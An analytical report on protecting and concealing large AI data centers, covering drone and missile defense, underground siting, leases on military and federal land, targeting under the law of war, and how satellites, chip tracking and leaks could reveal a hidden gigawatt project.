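The cheapest physical measures protect the equipment outside the buildings. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, a data center research body, told Stokel-Walker that operators can build screens around generators and ventilation units and hang nets or screens overhead to hinder aerial reconnaissance. Screens around the equipment stop fragments and rifle fire, and nets can catch small drones, but neither stops a missile or a long-range drone with a large warhead. Cooling units also can't be sealed completely because they need airflow.

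Russia has gone furthest in writing down measures to protect data centers from attack. In October, its Digital Development Ministry sent operators guidelines that sort data centers into three tiers, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes*. The top tier covers sites whose loss could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more, the second covers regionally or economically important systems that could be out for four hours or more, and the third covers ordinary corporate sites. For existing buildings, the guidelines recommend camouflage, reinforced structures, electronic warfare equipment and drone defenses. New buildings should shield their server halls, cooling and power supplies from shock waves and shrapnel, according to Cybernews' *Russian data centers seek cover from Ukraine's drones*.

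Cybernews reports that the protective measures would raise the price of data center services by about 10 percent. TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026) quotes an investment director, Roman Chustuzian, who estimates that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections would cost 5 to 10 percent as much as the facility. He compares this with losing 87 percent of the facility's value and months of operation, but neither report explains where the 87 percent comes from.

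If both of Chustuzian's numbers are right, spending 10 percent pays off only if it cuts the chance of such a loss by about 12 percentage points over the life of the building. In 2026, an operator near Moscow could reasonably hope for that if the nets work, but an operator in Ohio probably couldn't unless it expected a war. A government in an AI race might still spend the money, because it would also count the months it would lose.

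For an American campus, a similar percentage is a large sum but a small part of the budget. Forbes cites a projection by the property company JLL that land, power and buildings cost about $12 million per megawatt, excluding chips. Forbes estimates that security firms could earn up to $150 billion from the 250 gigawatts that OpenAI's chief executive says he will need. That upper limit is 5 percent of the projected cost without chips, or $600 million per gigawatt. It covers fences, sensors, fortified walls and guards, but not drone defense.

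Drone defense begins with detection, and Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* describes the blind spots of each type of sensor. Receivers that pick up the identification signals of law-abiding drones miss the custom-built drones that matter most. Radar detects drones that send no signal, but it needs a clear line of sight and careful tuning to the site. Cameras work poorly in bad weather, and microphones work poorly amid the noise of a campus's cooling fans. Combining several types of sensor covers more of the gaps but costs more.

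An operator that detects an incoming drone still has to stop it. Jamming breaks the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but some newer drones send no control signals, Stokel-Walker reports. In most countries, a private operator also needs official permission to jam a drone or shoot it down.

### Air and missile defense

Companies cannot buy the stronger defenses. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* notes that technology firms have good security staff but no armies or air defenses. It proposes that Washington declare that an attack on critical American companies is an attack on the United States, share intelligence with them faster, and consider acting as a backup insurer where policies exclude war. Only the intelligence sharing would help on the day of an attack, because the declaration is meant to discourage attackers and the insurance would pay afterwards.

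The analyst Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, argues that data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the oil refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have defended for decades. He thinks what matters is whether governments give data centers the same protection or treat them as commercial property. He is right that a campus is no softer than a refinery, but defending one against missiles is expensive. Interceptors cost millions of dollars each, and a defender has to use one, often two, against every incoming weapon. Cheaper guns and interceptor drones improve the odds against slow drones but do little against missiles. An air-defense battery also guards only a limited area, so each one that protects a campus is unavailable to an air base or a city.

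Hendrycks and colleagues claim that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. These missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver, so defenders have little time to react and can't predict their path. They cite no source for the claim, and it is too strong as a statement about all hypersonic missiles. In May 2023 an American-made Patriot air defense battery shot down a Russian Kinzhal missile over Ukraine, as the Pentagon confirmed. Russia calls the Kinzhal hypersonic, though many analysts regard it as a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft, which is easier to intercept than a weapon that glides and turns.

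Air defenses probably can't protect a large AI campus from a determined attacker, even one without hypersonic missiles. An attacker with hundreds of ordinary missiles can fire more of them than the defenders have interceptors, and a few hits are enough to stop a data center from working. The 2026 strikes in the Gulf are only weak evidence for this, because it isn't clear how much of the local air defense was covering Amazon's buildings.

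### Spares and repair times

Spare equipment can shorten the repair time after an attack, though it can't prevent one. A campus that stores extra transformers, generators and cooling units well away from the ones in use only has to install them, rather than wait for suppliers to deliver replacements. Harris and Harris report that many critical data center components are on multi-year back-order, though they don't give a figure for each. They add that special government powers could shorten the wait considerably.

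The wait for transformers and generators could lengthen in a crisis. Chinese factories make many of them, and Harris and Harris expect that China would quietly divert them to its own projects if it were in an AI race with the United States. Buying spares in advance would avoid this problem, but it would tie up money and scarce equipment that other sites are waiting for.

Spare chips are a poor safeguard because they lose value with each new generation. Replacing destroyed chips depends on the plants that make and package the most advanced ones, of which there are fewer than a dozen worldwide, according to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a quantitative model of strikes on AI compute. While those plants keep running, each year adds more compute than the one before, so a country that lost most of its chips could make up much of the loss from new production. A single company's wait would depend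 on its place in the queue, and a government that cared about the project could move it to the front.

A destroyed campus would take the longest to replace. Jones estimates that building a data center above ground takes one and a half to three years, and the new one would also need a grid connection. Estimated repair times range from weeks, if spares are available, to several years, with the security lead's guess of six to twelve months in between. These estimates come from practitioners and journalists, not systematic studies of damaged sites, and those for back-ordered parts could change quickly with demand.

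### Burial

Putting the machines underground is the most thorough form of hardening and the most disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it is impractical for a large AI project. They estimate, without citing a source, that construction would take three to five times as long as for a standard data center. They add that it would cost much more, present cooling problems that smaller underground sites don't have, and make installing newer chips very expensive. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja later made a more cautious claim, that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily.

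Larry Hall, who owns a Kansas firm that sells space in bunkers, gave Jones a much lower estimate. He expects an underground data center to take up to about twice as long to build, at more than three years compared with one and a half to three above ground. In the United States, he estimates it would cost over $2,000 per square foot, about double the cost above ground. A shelter the size of an average data center might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. His firm's cheapest offer was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million, far less per square foot than digging a new one.

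The two estimates are for projects of different sizes. Hall has a commercial interest in making burial sound feasible, and most of his clients want to bury less than a city block. Hendrycks and colleagues have the opposite interest, because their theory of deterrence depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, but their estimate is for a site of the right size. Applied to the first phase of Abilene, which took thirteen months, their multiple gives a build time of between three and five and a half years. Nobody has published a schedule for a buried gigawatt campus that would settle the matter.

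Existing underground sites show that burial works at a smaller scale. Companies run data centers in old mines and bunkers, including a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania and a former olivine mine in Norway that uses cold fjord water for cooling. The American military began excavating its command center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, in 1961 and had it running in 1966, with about five acres of floor space. But its cooling system had to remove only a tiny fraction of the heat that a modern training campus produces.

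A buried gigawatt campus could not be hidden completely, because it would have to release its heat into the air or a body of water. It would also need a gigawatt of electricity. An operator could generate that power underground, but a large plant needs its own fuel, air and cooling. Burial therefore protects the chips very well but the power and cooling supply much less, so an attacker might still halt work for months without damaging any servers.

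Delay is probably a bigger obstacle to burying a large AI campus than construction cost. Even if burial doubled the construction cost of $12 million per megawatt, it would add about $12 billion per gigawatt, which is less than the chips would cost. If the loss that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a 100-megawatt site grows in proportion to size, each year of digging would cost a gigawatt campus roughly $5.5 billion, not counting any ground lost to competitors.

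A developer could shorten the work by starting from a mine or quarry. In October the governor of Russia's Kemerovo region offered the region's depleted open-pit mines as data center sites, according to the Kyiv Independent. Building underwater looks less attractive. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that underground sites are much easier to maintain, and that an underwater site would make economic sense only for an operator who mainly wanted concealment.

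### Saboteurs, regional powers and great powers

Hardening works best against small groups, which exist in the United States as well as in war zones. Someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Direct attacks by such groups have been rare, and the Uptime Institute (2026) noted in August that very few drone incidents at data centers had become public. If the Gladstone team is right, a capable small group could cause months of damage to an unprepared site. After one such attack, the police and a better fence would probably make a second much harder, and a stock of spare parts would limit the effect. Power lines outside the fence remain exposed, as they do at every large factory.

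A regional power with drones can attack repeatedly, as Iran did in Bahrain, which makes spare parts and repair crews much less useful. Screens and jammers reduce the damage from each raid, but only air defense reduces the number of drones that arrive, and the raids may last as long as the war. Distance from the attacker helps a great deal, but Serhiy Petrenko, who used to run Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimates that about 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in and around Moscow, within range of Ukraine's long-range drones.

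Most American campuses are out of range of anything Iran could launch from its own territory, but War on the Rocks suggested that data centers could be attacked the way Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb, by launching drones from trucks hidden deep inside the country. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank quoted by Bisnow, wants defense planners to treat strikes on American data centers as a serious and imminent threat. The evidence for "imminent" is thin, since no state has struck an American data center.

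Burying a campus might protect it from every regional power but still leave it within reach of at least one great power. Iran built its uranium enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain, and Israel, which had been bombing Iranian nuclear sites for more than a week in June 2025, lacked the weapons to destroy the halls. The United States then dropped a dozen of its heaviest penetrating bombs on the site from stealth bombers that no other country has.

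Hardening a single site would at best delay a successful attack by a great power that is willing to start a war. But *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, each perhaps with several separate buildings, to slow American or Chinese AI by one to five years. The estimate depends on uncertain forecasts of chip production and research progress, and it assumes that the victim keeps building through the attacks and that compute is spread out roughly as it is now. A country that moved its frontier training to one campus would leave an attacker with far fewer targets, and would need almost perfect air defenses to compensate.

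Hardening can still change what kind of attack a great power has to make. Harris and Harris concede that nobody can build an impenetrable fortress. They aim instead for a site that an enemy can disable only in a way that reveals who did it, which makes a threat of retaliation believable. If only missiles could shut down a campus, and not a few people with cheap equipment, a rival would have to choose between leaving it alone and openly attacking another nuclear power. On this reasoning, the first few percent spent on screens, spares and drone detection matter more than their effect against missiles would suggest, because they remove the attacks that a rival could hope to deny. Hendrycks and Khoja warn, however, that very heavy fortification might itself look like an escalation.

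## Does building on federal or military land protect an AI project?

AI projects on federal or military land get less protection than they might appear to, and in a war a neighboring base may attract attacks. Military bases look like a cheap way to protect an AI campus because they already have fences, patrols and armed guards. Since 2025 the US government has offered private developers land on Army and Air Force bases and on Department of Energy nuclear sites.

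### What the government offers

Joe Biden began the policy in his last week as president. In an executive order on January 14, 2025, he told the Defense and Energy departments to look for sites for large AI data centers, and called on developers to plan against physical attack, hacking and theft. Donald Trump revoked it on July 23 with his own order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Under Trump's order, the Interior and Energy departments offer land for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, and the Pentagon may lease out suitable parts of its bases.

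The military uses an "enhanced use lease" to rent out land that it doesn't fully use. The government keeps the land, and the company finances, builds and runs the data center.

The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and later chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* describes them as well placed for large data centers and new power plants.

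The table shows the projects' progress as of late 2026. The Energy Department entries come mainly from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026); NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons; Newsday (2026); and Hellbender Press's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026). The Army entries come from the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) and WTOP News's *Proposed Fort Bliss data center could use more power than all* (2026).

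| Site | Builder and operator | Planned power | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky (Energy) | Brookfield, an investment firm; NextEra Energy owns the power plants | 1.8 GW | Partnership announced in July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina (Energy) | Amentum, a government contractor | 1 GW | Lease under negotiation since July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (Energy) | None | Not set | Department turning proposals down for now |
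| Idaho National Laboratory (Energy) | None named | Not set | Applications closed in November 2025 |
| Portsmouth, Ohio (Energy) | A partnership with SoftBank, a Japanese investor | 10 GW | Groundbreaking in March 2026 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Carlyle, an investment firm | 3 GW by 2029 | Conditional selection |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | CyrusOne, a data center company | Not published | Conditional selection; first operation planned for fiscal 2029 |
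| Five Air Force bases | Private tenants | At least 100 MW per project | No bids at one base; no winners named at the others |

The published figures add up to almost 16 gigawatts, and Portsmouth, which was not among the four chosen sites, accounts for more than 60 percent of that. If the developers build everything they have announced, most of the program's AI capacity will be at Portsmouth, even though its sites are spread over several states.

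Much of the planned construction on federal land may not happen on schedule. Brookfield notes that the Paducah project still depends on definitive agreements. The data center there could open as early as 2028, according to a fact sheet from Paducah American Energy Hub (2026), but the Energy Department expects construction to finish in 2031 and NextEra Energy (2026) expects 2032. At Idaho National Laboratory, the department planned to choose a developer by December 19, 2025, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (2025), but it doesn't seem to have named one.

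The Air Force had the least success. It offered more than 3,000 acres at five bases in October 2025, but the companies in its selection process decided not to bid for the land at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, Miller reports in a notice from the base. It has also invited companies to build up to 12 data centers on three bases in Alaska, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*.

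### Was security the motive?

Trump's order is mainly meant to speed up construction "by easing Federal regulatory burdens", and most of its sections deal with environmental reviews, permits and financing. A project can qualify for help because it protects national security, but also because it is large or expensive. The order makes military leases subject to "security and force protection considerations", which concern the safety of the base at least as much as that of the tenant. It doesn't require projects to guard model weights or prepare for drones, so revoking Biden's order removed the security planning that Biden had asked for.

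The best evidence for a security motive comes from Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss. He told reporters that the military has to protect its servers, so building them on bases has "great utility." But he was talking about the military's own data, such as soldiers' pay records. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, attributed the choice of Fort Bliss to its unused land and El Paso's water and electricity infrastructure.

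According to The National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026), the 2025 offers had mixed results, partly because companies were wary of security requirements when they could find comparable private land. According to the same article, bases were becoming more attractive by November 2026. Local opposition had made private sites harder to get, and bases offered better physical security and some relief from local land-use rules.

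Federal land does not guarantee speed either. Leasing it counts as a federal action, so it triggers an environmental review that a purely private project may avoid, and the Army won't sign a lease until that review is complete. At Fort Bliss, the Army hopes to have about 100 megawatts running by the end of 2027, two years after it asked for proposals. OpenAI's somewhat larger first phase at Abilene, on private land, took thirteen months, counting only construction.

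### What a tenant gets

The most obvious benefit of building on military land is the base's perimeter, but a tenant may end up outside it. The Air Force advertised its California land as "military-patrolled federal property" in Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*. The same page says the service will try to move the base's fence so that the tenant's workers can reach the site without passing through base security. Where it can't, the workers will have to meet the base's security requirements. Moving the fence is more convenient for the company, but it leaves the site with roughly the protection of a private campus.

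*Army announces conditional lease awards for domestic critical mineral processing facilities* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes the same type of lease and says that the Army "acts purely as a landlord" and the tenant pays to secure the facility. Soldiers nearby would presumably respond to an armed attack, but that model does not oblige the Army to station air defenses around a tenant's servers.

The Army's rules on ownership and supply may do more against spies, because they address infiltration through owners and suppliers. Its request of November 19, 2026, invites companies to build power plants at nine bases, with the option of adding data centers. Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026) reports that bidders must have majority American ownership, that the Army will check each proposal for undue foreign influence, and that supply rules exclude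 certain foreign companies. The Army's first choice for any data center is a hardened, physically isolated campus built to the intelligence agencies' standards for Top Secret work. However, the Army has not yet chosen any companies and does not promise to buy any of the capacity.

Airspace restrictions are a smaller advantage. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricts drone flights over many military bases and some nuclear sites. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to let owners of other critical sites apply for similar restrictions, but the agency still hadn't proposed the rule by June 2025, when Trump ordered it to. A restriction keeps hobbyists away, so guards can treat any remaining drone as suspicious, but it doesn't physically stop an attacker.

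### Who may stop a drone

American law treats a drone as an aircraft. A private guard who shoots one down risks prosecution under the aircraft sabotage statute, and jamming one breaks communications law. Congress has exempted the Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments in certain places and for certain purposes. The exemptions cover the agencies and the people they authorize, so a company doesn't get one by renting land on a base.

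Whether the agency may use its powers to protect a tenant depends on the site. For years the military's statute covered only facilities tied to listed missions, such as nuclear deterrence, missile defense, special operations and major weapons testing. Edwards and Dugway easily fit that list because they are test ranges, but Fort Bliss, home of an armored division, fits less obviously. Pentagon guidance announced in January 2026 gave the armed services more freedom to choose which facilities to protect and let commanders act against drones beyond the fence line.

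The Energy Department's statute on drone defenses covers sites that store or use special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Savannah River holds plutonium. Paducah stopped enriching uranium in 2013, so a tenant there has a weaker claim to federal drone defenses than one at Savannah River, although its campus would be bigger.

Guards at a covered base would probably treat a drone heading for a server hall inside the perimeter as a threat to the base. A commercial campus behind its own relocated fence is a harder case, because the military would have to argue that protecting it serves a military mission.

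Private land has also gained some protection from drones. The defense act that Trump signed in December 2025 includes the SAFER SKIES Act, which allows trained state and local police to disable dangerous drones. A campus on private land can therefore get help from local police if they have the training, the equipment and enough warning, but its own guards still can't legally disable drones.

Legal authority doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The Wall Street Journal reported that unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights in December 2023 and that the military did not shoot them down. Officials worried about harming people below, and they had few suitable tools.

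These statutes matter most in peacetime, against covert drone attacks that a campus might survive. In an open war, the armed forces can legally shoot down enemy weapons anywhere over the country, so protection depends on where they have placed their interceptors. Fort Bliss has missile defense units, but the Army trains them there and deploys them abroad.

### The danger from next door

A base and its tenant also create risks for each other. In Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* (2025), Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that letting many outsiders onto a base leaves "a lot of room for potential espionage, let alone sabotage". Her concern is for the base, especially Edwards, where the Air Force tests aircraft. But the military's answer is to separate the tenant from the base, which removes much of the protection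 the tenant came for.

Building on a military base deters covert attackers, because anyone who cuts a fence or launches a drone there is attacking the American military as well as a company, and can expect a harsher response. In a major war, the location would instead add risk. A rival would have reasons to strike bases whether or not they held AI chips, and a weapon aimed at a runway might cut off the campus's power or cooling. The Emirati Stargate site, near Al Dhafra Air Base, already faces this risk.

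### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict limits what warring parties may attack. Its standard definition of a military objective appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Iran never ratified the treaty, but governments and lawyers widely treat the definition as binding on every state.

An object is a lawful military target only if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Otherwise it is a civilian object, and nobody may deliberately attack it.

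Even if a target passes the test, the rule of proportionality forbids attacking it when the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also do what is feasible to verify the target beforehand.

Servers are not military by nature, so whether a data center is a military objective usually depends on its current or intended future use. Under the traditional view, a building that serves both soldiers and civilians is a military objective as a whole, and the commander considers the civilian part only when weighing proportionality. Some lawyers would assess clearly separate parts of a building individually.

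The test is hard to apply from outside, as the case of Amazon's data centers shows. In March, Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately attacked the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). The wording may be a poor translation, but taken literally it reverses the legal order, since an attacker has to establish a site's role before striking it.

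Iran had some basis for suspicion, since Amazon is one of the Pentagon's cloud contractors. Several news organizations reported that during the war with Iran, the military used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Running those tasks would clearly make an effective contribution to military action.

But the test applies to a particular building, not to the company that owns it. Iran would need good reason to think this work ran in Bahrain or the Emirates, and no public evidence shows that it did. Amazon declined to comment, and Kahn notes that outsiders don't know whether the strikes affected any military computing. Amazon also has separate American regions for sensitive government work, so much of that work may never have run in the Gulf. However, the law judges commanders by the information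 they had at the time, and Iran may have had intelligence it hasn't published.

The military advantage of a strike is also doubtful. If a military customer can move its work to another region within hours, destroying one building gains the attacker little. Good backups therefore weaken both the legal case for a strike and its effect. Striking a project with all its chips on one campus would give the attacker a much clearer advantage.

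Proportionality is even harder to judge. The strikes disrupted civilian services and destroyed some customers' data. Most lawyers would count foreseeable deaths from an outage, for example at a hospital, as civilian harm, but not inconvenience. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data is damage to a civilian object.

### Applying the test to an American campus

At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would sell most of the computing capacity to commercial customers, and the military would have its own, more secure portion. In exchange for each lease, the Army is to receive computing power for its AI-driven weapons and decision-making systems, according to The Washington Times (2026). That use would almost certainly make the military portion a lawful target in a war. Putting it in a separate building would help protect the commercial halls only if they also had separate power and cooling.

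The Air Force expects mainly commercial use of the data centers on its land and does not promise to be a customer, so its tenants seem safer. However, if a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force requires first claim on its electricity during a grid outage. The Army's November request goes further, requiring the developer to start supplying the base within an hour of an outage and continue for at least 14 days. A generator meant to keep a base running in an emergency arguably has a military purpose from the day it opens, so an attacker could lawfully target it and cut power to a purely commercial data center as well as the base.

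The location affects how much civilian harm an attacker has to weigh. Nieberg's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (2026) describes possible sites at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg within half a mile of homes. A strike there could kill many more people than one at Dugway, in the Utah desert. Some strategists recommend remote sites because they would make a confrontation less dangerous, but remoteness also removes the strongest legal objection to a strike, which is the harm to civilians.

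Moving to private land wouldn't restore civilian status to a campus that does military work. A government-run project that trained models for weapons or intelligence would clearly be a military objective on any land, since governments have long treated weapons research and production that way. A commercial developer training a general-purpose model could argue that any military benefit from its work is too distant for an attack to offer a definite military advantage.

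Pentagon doctrine would make that argument harder to win. Its definition of military objectives includes objects that sustain an enemy's ability to wage war, such as oil exports that pay for the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many governments consider this too broad, but a rival that adopted the definition could claim that a large AI company's revenue justified bombing its campus.

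All of these rules apply only in war. In peacetime, the United Nations Charter forbids a state from bombing a rival's campus except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, even if the campus is used only for military work.

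## Could a gigawatt-scale national project be hidden from rival intelligence services?

A state probably couldn't hide a gigawatt campus from another great power, but it might well hide its purpose. A large project shows signs such as its buildings, power supply, heat, chip purchases, staff and leaks. Reuters reported that Iran's armed forces published a map of Stargate UAE before its location was public.

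### Buildings and power lines

The best public evidence of what satellites reveal comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry. Its *Methodology* describes how staff find AI data centers and estimate their size. They start with news, company statements and permits, then search satellite images for cooling units on or around a building, a row of backup generators beside it, and a substation nearby. Together, these features distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. After reading that Amazon had built in Madison County, Mississippi, the staff searched images of the county, spotted a large area of cleared land and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

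Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when land clearing starts and when roofs go on. Few gigawatt-scale sites could go unnoticed in them, because the sites need so much land. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the land needed for the Abilene data center at more than 450 soccer fields.

Sharper commercial images let analysts estimate a site's power. Epoch's staff count the cooling units, use the size and number of each unit's fans to estimate how much heat it can remove, and convert the total into the computers' power use. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers on one building and estimated that the towers remove a total of 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow listed in a permit gives a similar figure of about 212 megawatts.

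The method is usually less accurate than that. Epoch expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When its staff mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch expects that design to become less viable as chips get hotter.

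Power lines, substations and on-site generators show how much electricity a site could draw, which limits its computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares the demand of a 1-gigawatt site to that of about a million American homes. Permits for backup generators often list their number and capacity. A government could keep its project's permits secret, but it would still have to build the power plant or transmission line. In China, substations are often covered by buildings, but cables still come out of the buildings.

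By December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. An intelligence service would certainly find more, because it has better satellites and Epoch concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States. But many owners announced their sites, so Epoch's record doesn't show how well its methods would work against someone trying to hide.

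### A gigawatt of heat

A campus that draws 1 gigawatt has to get rid of about 86.4 trillion joules of heat a day. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 million joules, so removing all the heat by evaporation would take about 35 million kilograms of water a day, or roughly 35,000 cubic meters. That is enough to supply the homes of about 110,000 Americans. The actual intake would be higher, because operators have to flush out some of the water before minerals build up in it.

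A 10-megawatt site would evaporate a hundredth as much water as a gigawatt campus, about 350 cubic meters a day, or what a little over 1,000 people use at home. A large hospital or office tower may have a cooling plant of similar size. If each of the seven cooling towers at Omaha removes about 30 megawatts, one has three times the capacity the small site needs, while the gigawatt campus would need 33.

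Dry cooling avoids the water by blowing air past coils of warm liquid. If the air leaves 15°C warmer than it arrived, removing a gigawatt of heat takes about 55,000 cubic meters of air per second. That requires many fans, which have to stand in the open. Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, and Epoch's staff could count 24 fans on each unit from above. Dry cooling also uses more electricity on hot days.

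Burying the campus wouldn't hide its heat. To discharge that heat into a river without warming the water by more than 3°C, the operator would need a flow of about 80 cubic meters a second, more than the average flow of the Thames at London. Thermal sensors on satellites can detect warm water and ground. Analysts who study North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex already use thermal images to judge whether its plants are running. Digging would also leave heaps of rock and require years of truck traffic.

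A state could better hide the project beside a facility that gives off a similar amount of heat. A nuclear power station that produces 1 gigawatt of electricity already discards about 2 gigawatts of heat. A state could also fill a converted aluminum smelter with chips and use the existing power lines, since a smelter that makes 600,000 tonnes a year draws about a gigawatt. However, shipments of raw material and metal would stop, and the site would need new cooling equipment because chips tolerate less heat than a smelter does. An analyst who knew the aluminum industry might notice these changes, but one looking only for new construction might miss them.

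A government could also hide the project among ordinary data centers. Epoch acknowledges that it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant share of AI compute. Twelve sites of about 83 megawatts each would add up to a gigawatt, but splitting the project this way only helps if distant sites can work together on one training run.

AI projects at the frontier are getting harder to hide because they need more power, but efficiency gains are making it easier to hide a project that only matches an earlier frontier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts, and projects that the leading machine in June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts. It also finds that computing per watt has improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. If that continues, matching the 2025 Colossus would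 take only about 70 megawatts five years later.

### Chip purchases

A gigawatt campus needs about half a million advanced AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them, so sales records are a good place to look for evidence of a hidden project. The records can show who bought the chips and when, but not where a dishonest buyer sent them or what the final owner is running on them.

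Smugglers have already moved enough chips into China to equip a large campus. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The publicly alleged cases add up to the equivalent of only about 300,000 H100s, and some of those chips may never have arrived. Nothing suggests that the smuggled chips all went to one project, but outsiders don't know where many of them are.

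Front companies can get around the factories' checks as well. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced about 3 million chip dies for the Chinese technology company Huawei through a proxy company, in breach of export restrictions. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. RAND estimates that these dies gave China computing power equal to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips. The case came to light in the autumn of 2024, after Huawei had received the dies.

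Even so, researchers who design ways to verify AI agreements tend to favor tracking chips over searching for buildings, partly because distributed training could let many small sites act as one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. An appendix covers ways to locate and monitor existing chips. The treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 20 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to pick out.

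Another proposal is to have chips report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Someone who extracted the key could fake the location by answering from elsewhere. Older chips would also need an update, which a hostile owner would refuse.

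### Hiring, silence and leaks

A national project would need hundreds or thousands of people with rare skills. Rival intelligence services could learn which skills it lacks from its job advertisements, and could tell that somebody is recruiting researchers when they leave companies without saying where they are going. Neither sign would show them how well the work is going. A government can also avoid advertising by taking over an existing company's staff, who may not have to move.

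A halt in scientific publishing can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb in secret. AI researchers at leading companies already publish much less than they used to, for commercial reasons, so a rival would learn less from a similar halt today.

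The Manhattan Project shows how much a government could once keep from its own public. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how Los Alamos, the laboratory town in New Mexico, did not appear on maps and scientists there received cover stories. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and officials asked newspapers not to mention atomic research. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Still, in March 1944 a Cleveland columnist described the closed town in print, named its director and repeated rumors about what it made. Soviet intelligence learned far more from its agents inside Los Alamos.

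Leaks are the one sign on this list that can reveal a project's purpose directly, but they are the easiest to fake. A government can spread false stories about its own project, so a rival has to work out which sources to believe. A modern state would still struggle to repeat the wartime secrecy, since commercial satellites photograph the whole planet and workers carry phones that record where they go.

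### Knowing what happens inside

Intelligence services can find a site years before they establish its purpose, as happened with Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, in tunnels near Qom. In September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the plant, apparently because it had learned that Western services knew of it. A few days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery together. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years and had waited to disclose it until they had strong evidence of its purpose.

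The secret came out before the plant was running. But the tunnels could have served many military purposes, and the services needed years to be confident that they were for enrichment. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which probably draw a few megawatts at most. A gigawatt AI campus would be much easier to find, but identifying its purpose could be just as hard. A training run may last only a few months, so it could finish before rival services knew what the campus was for.

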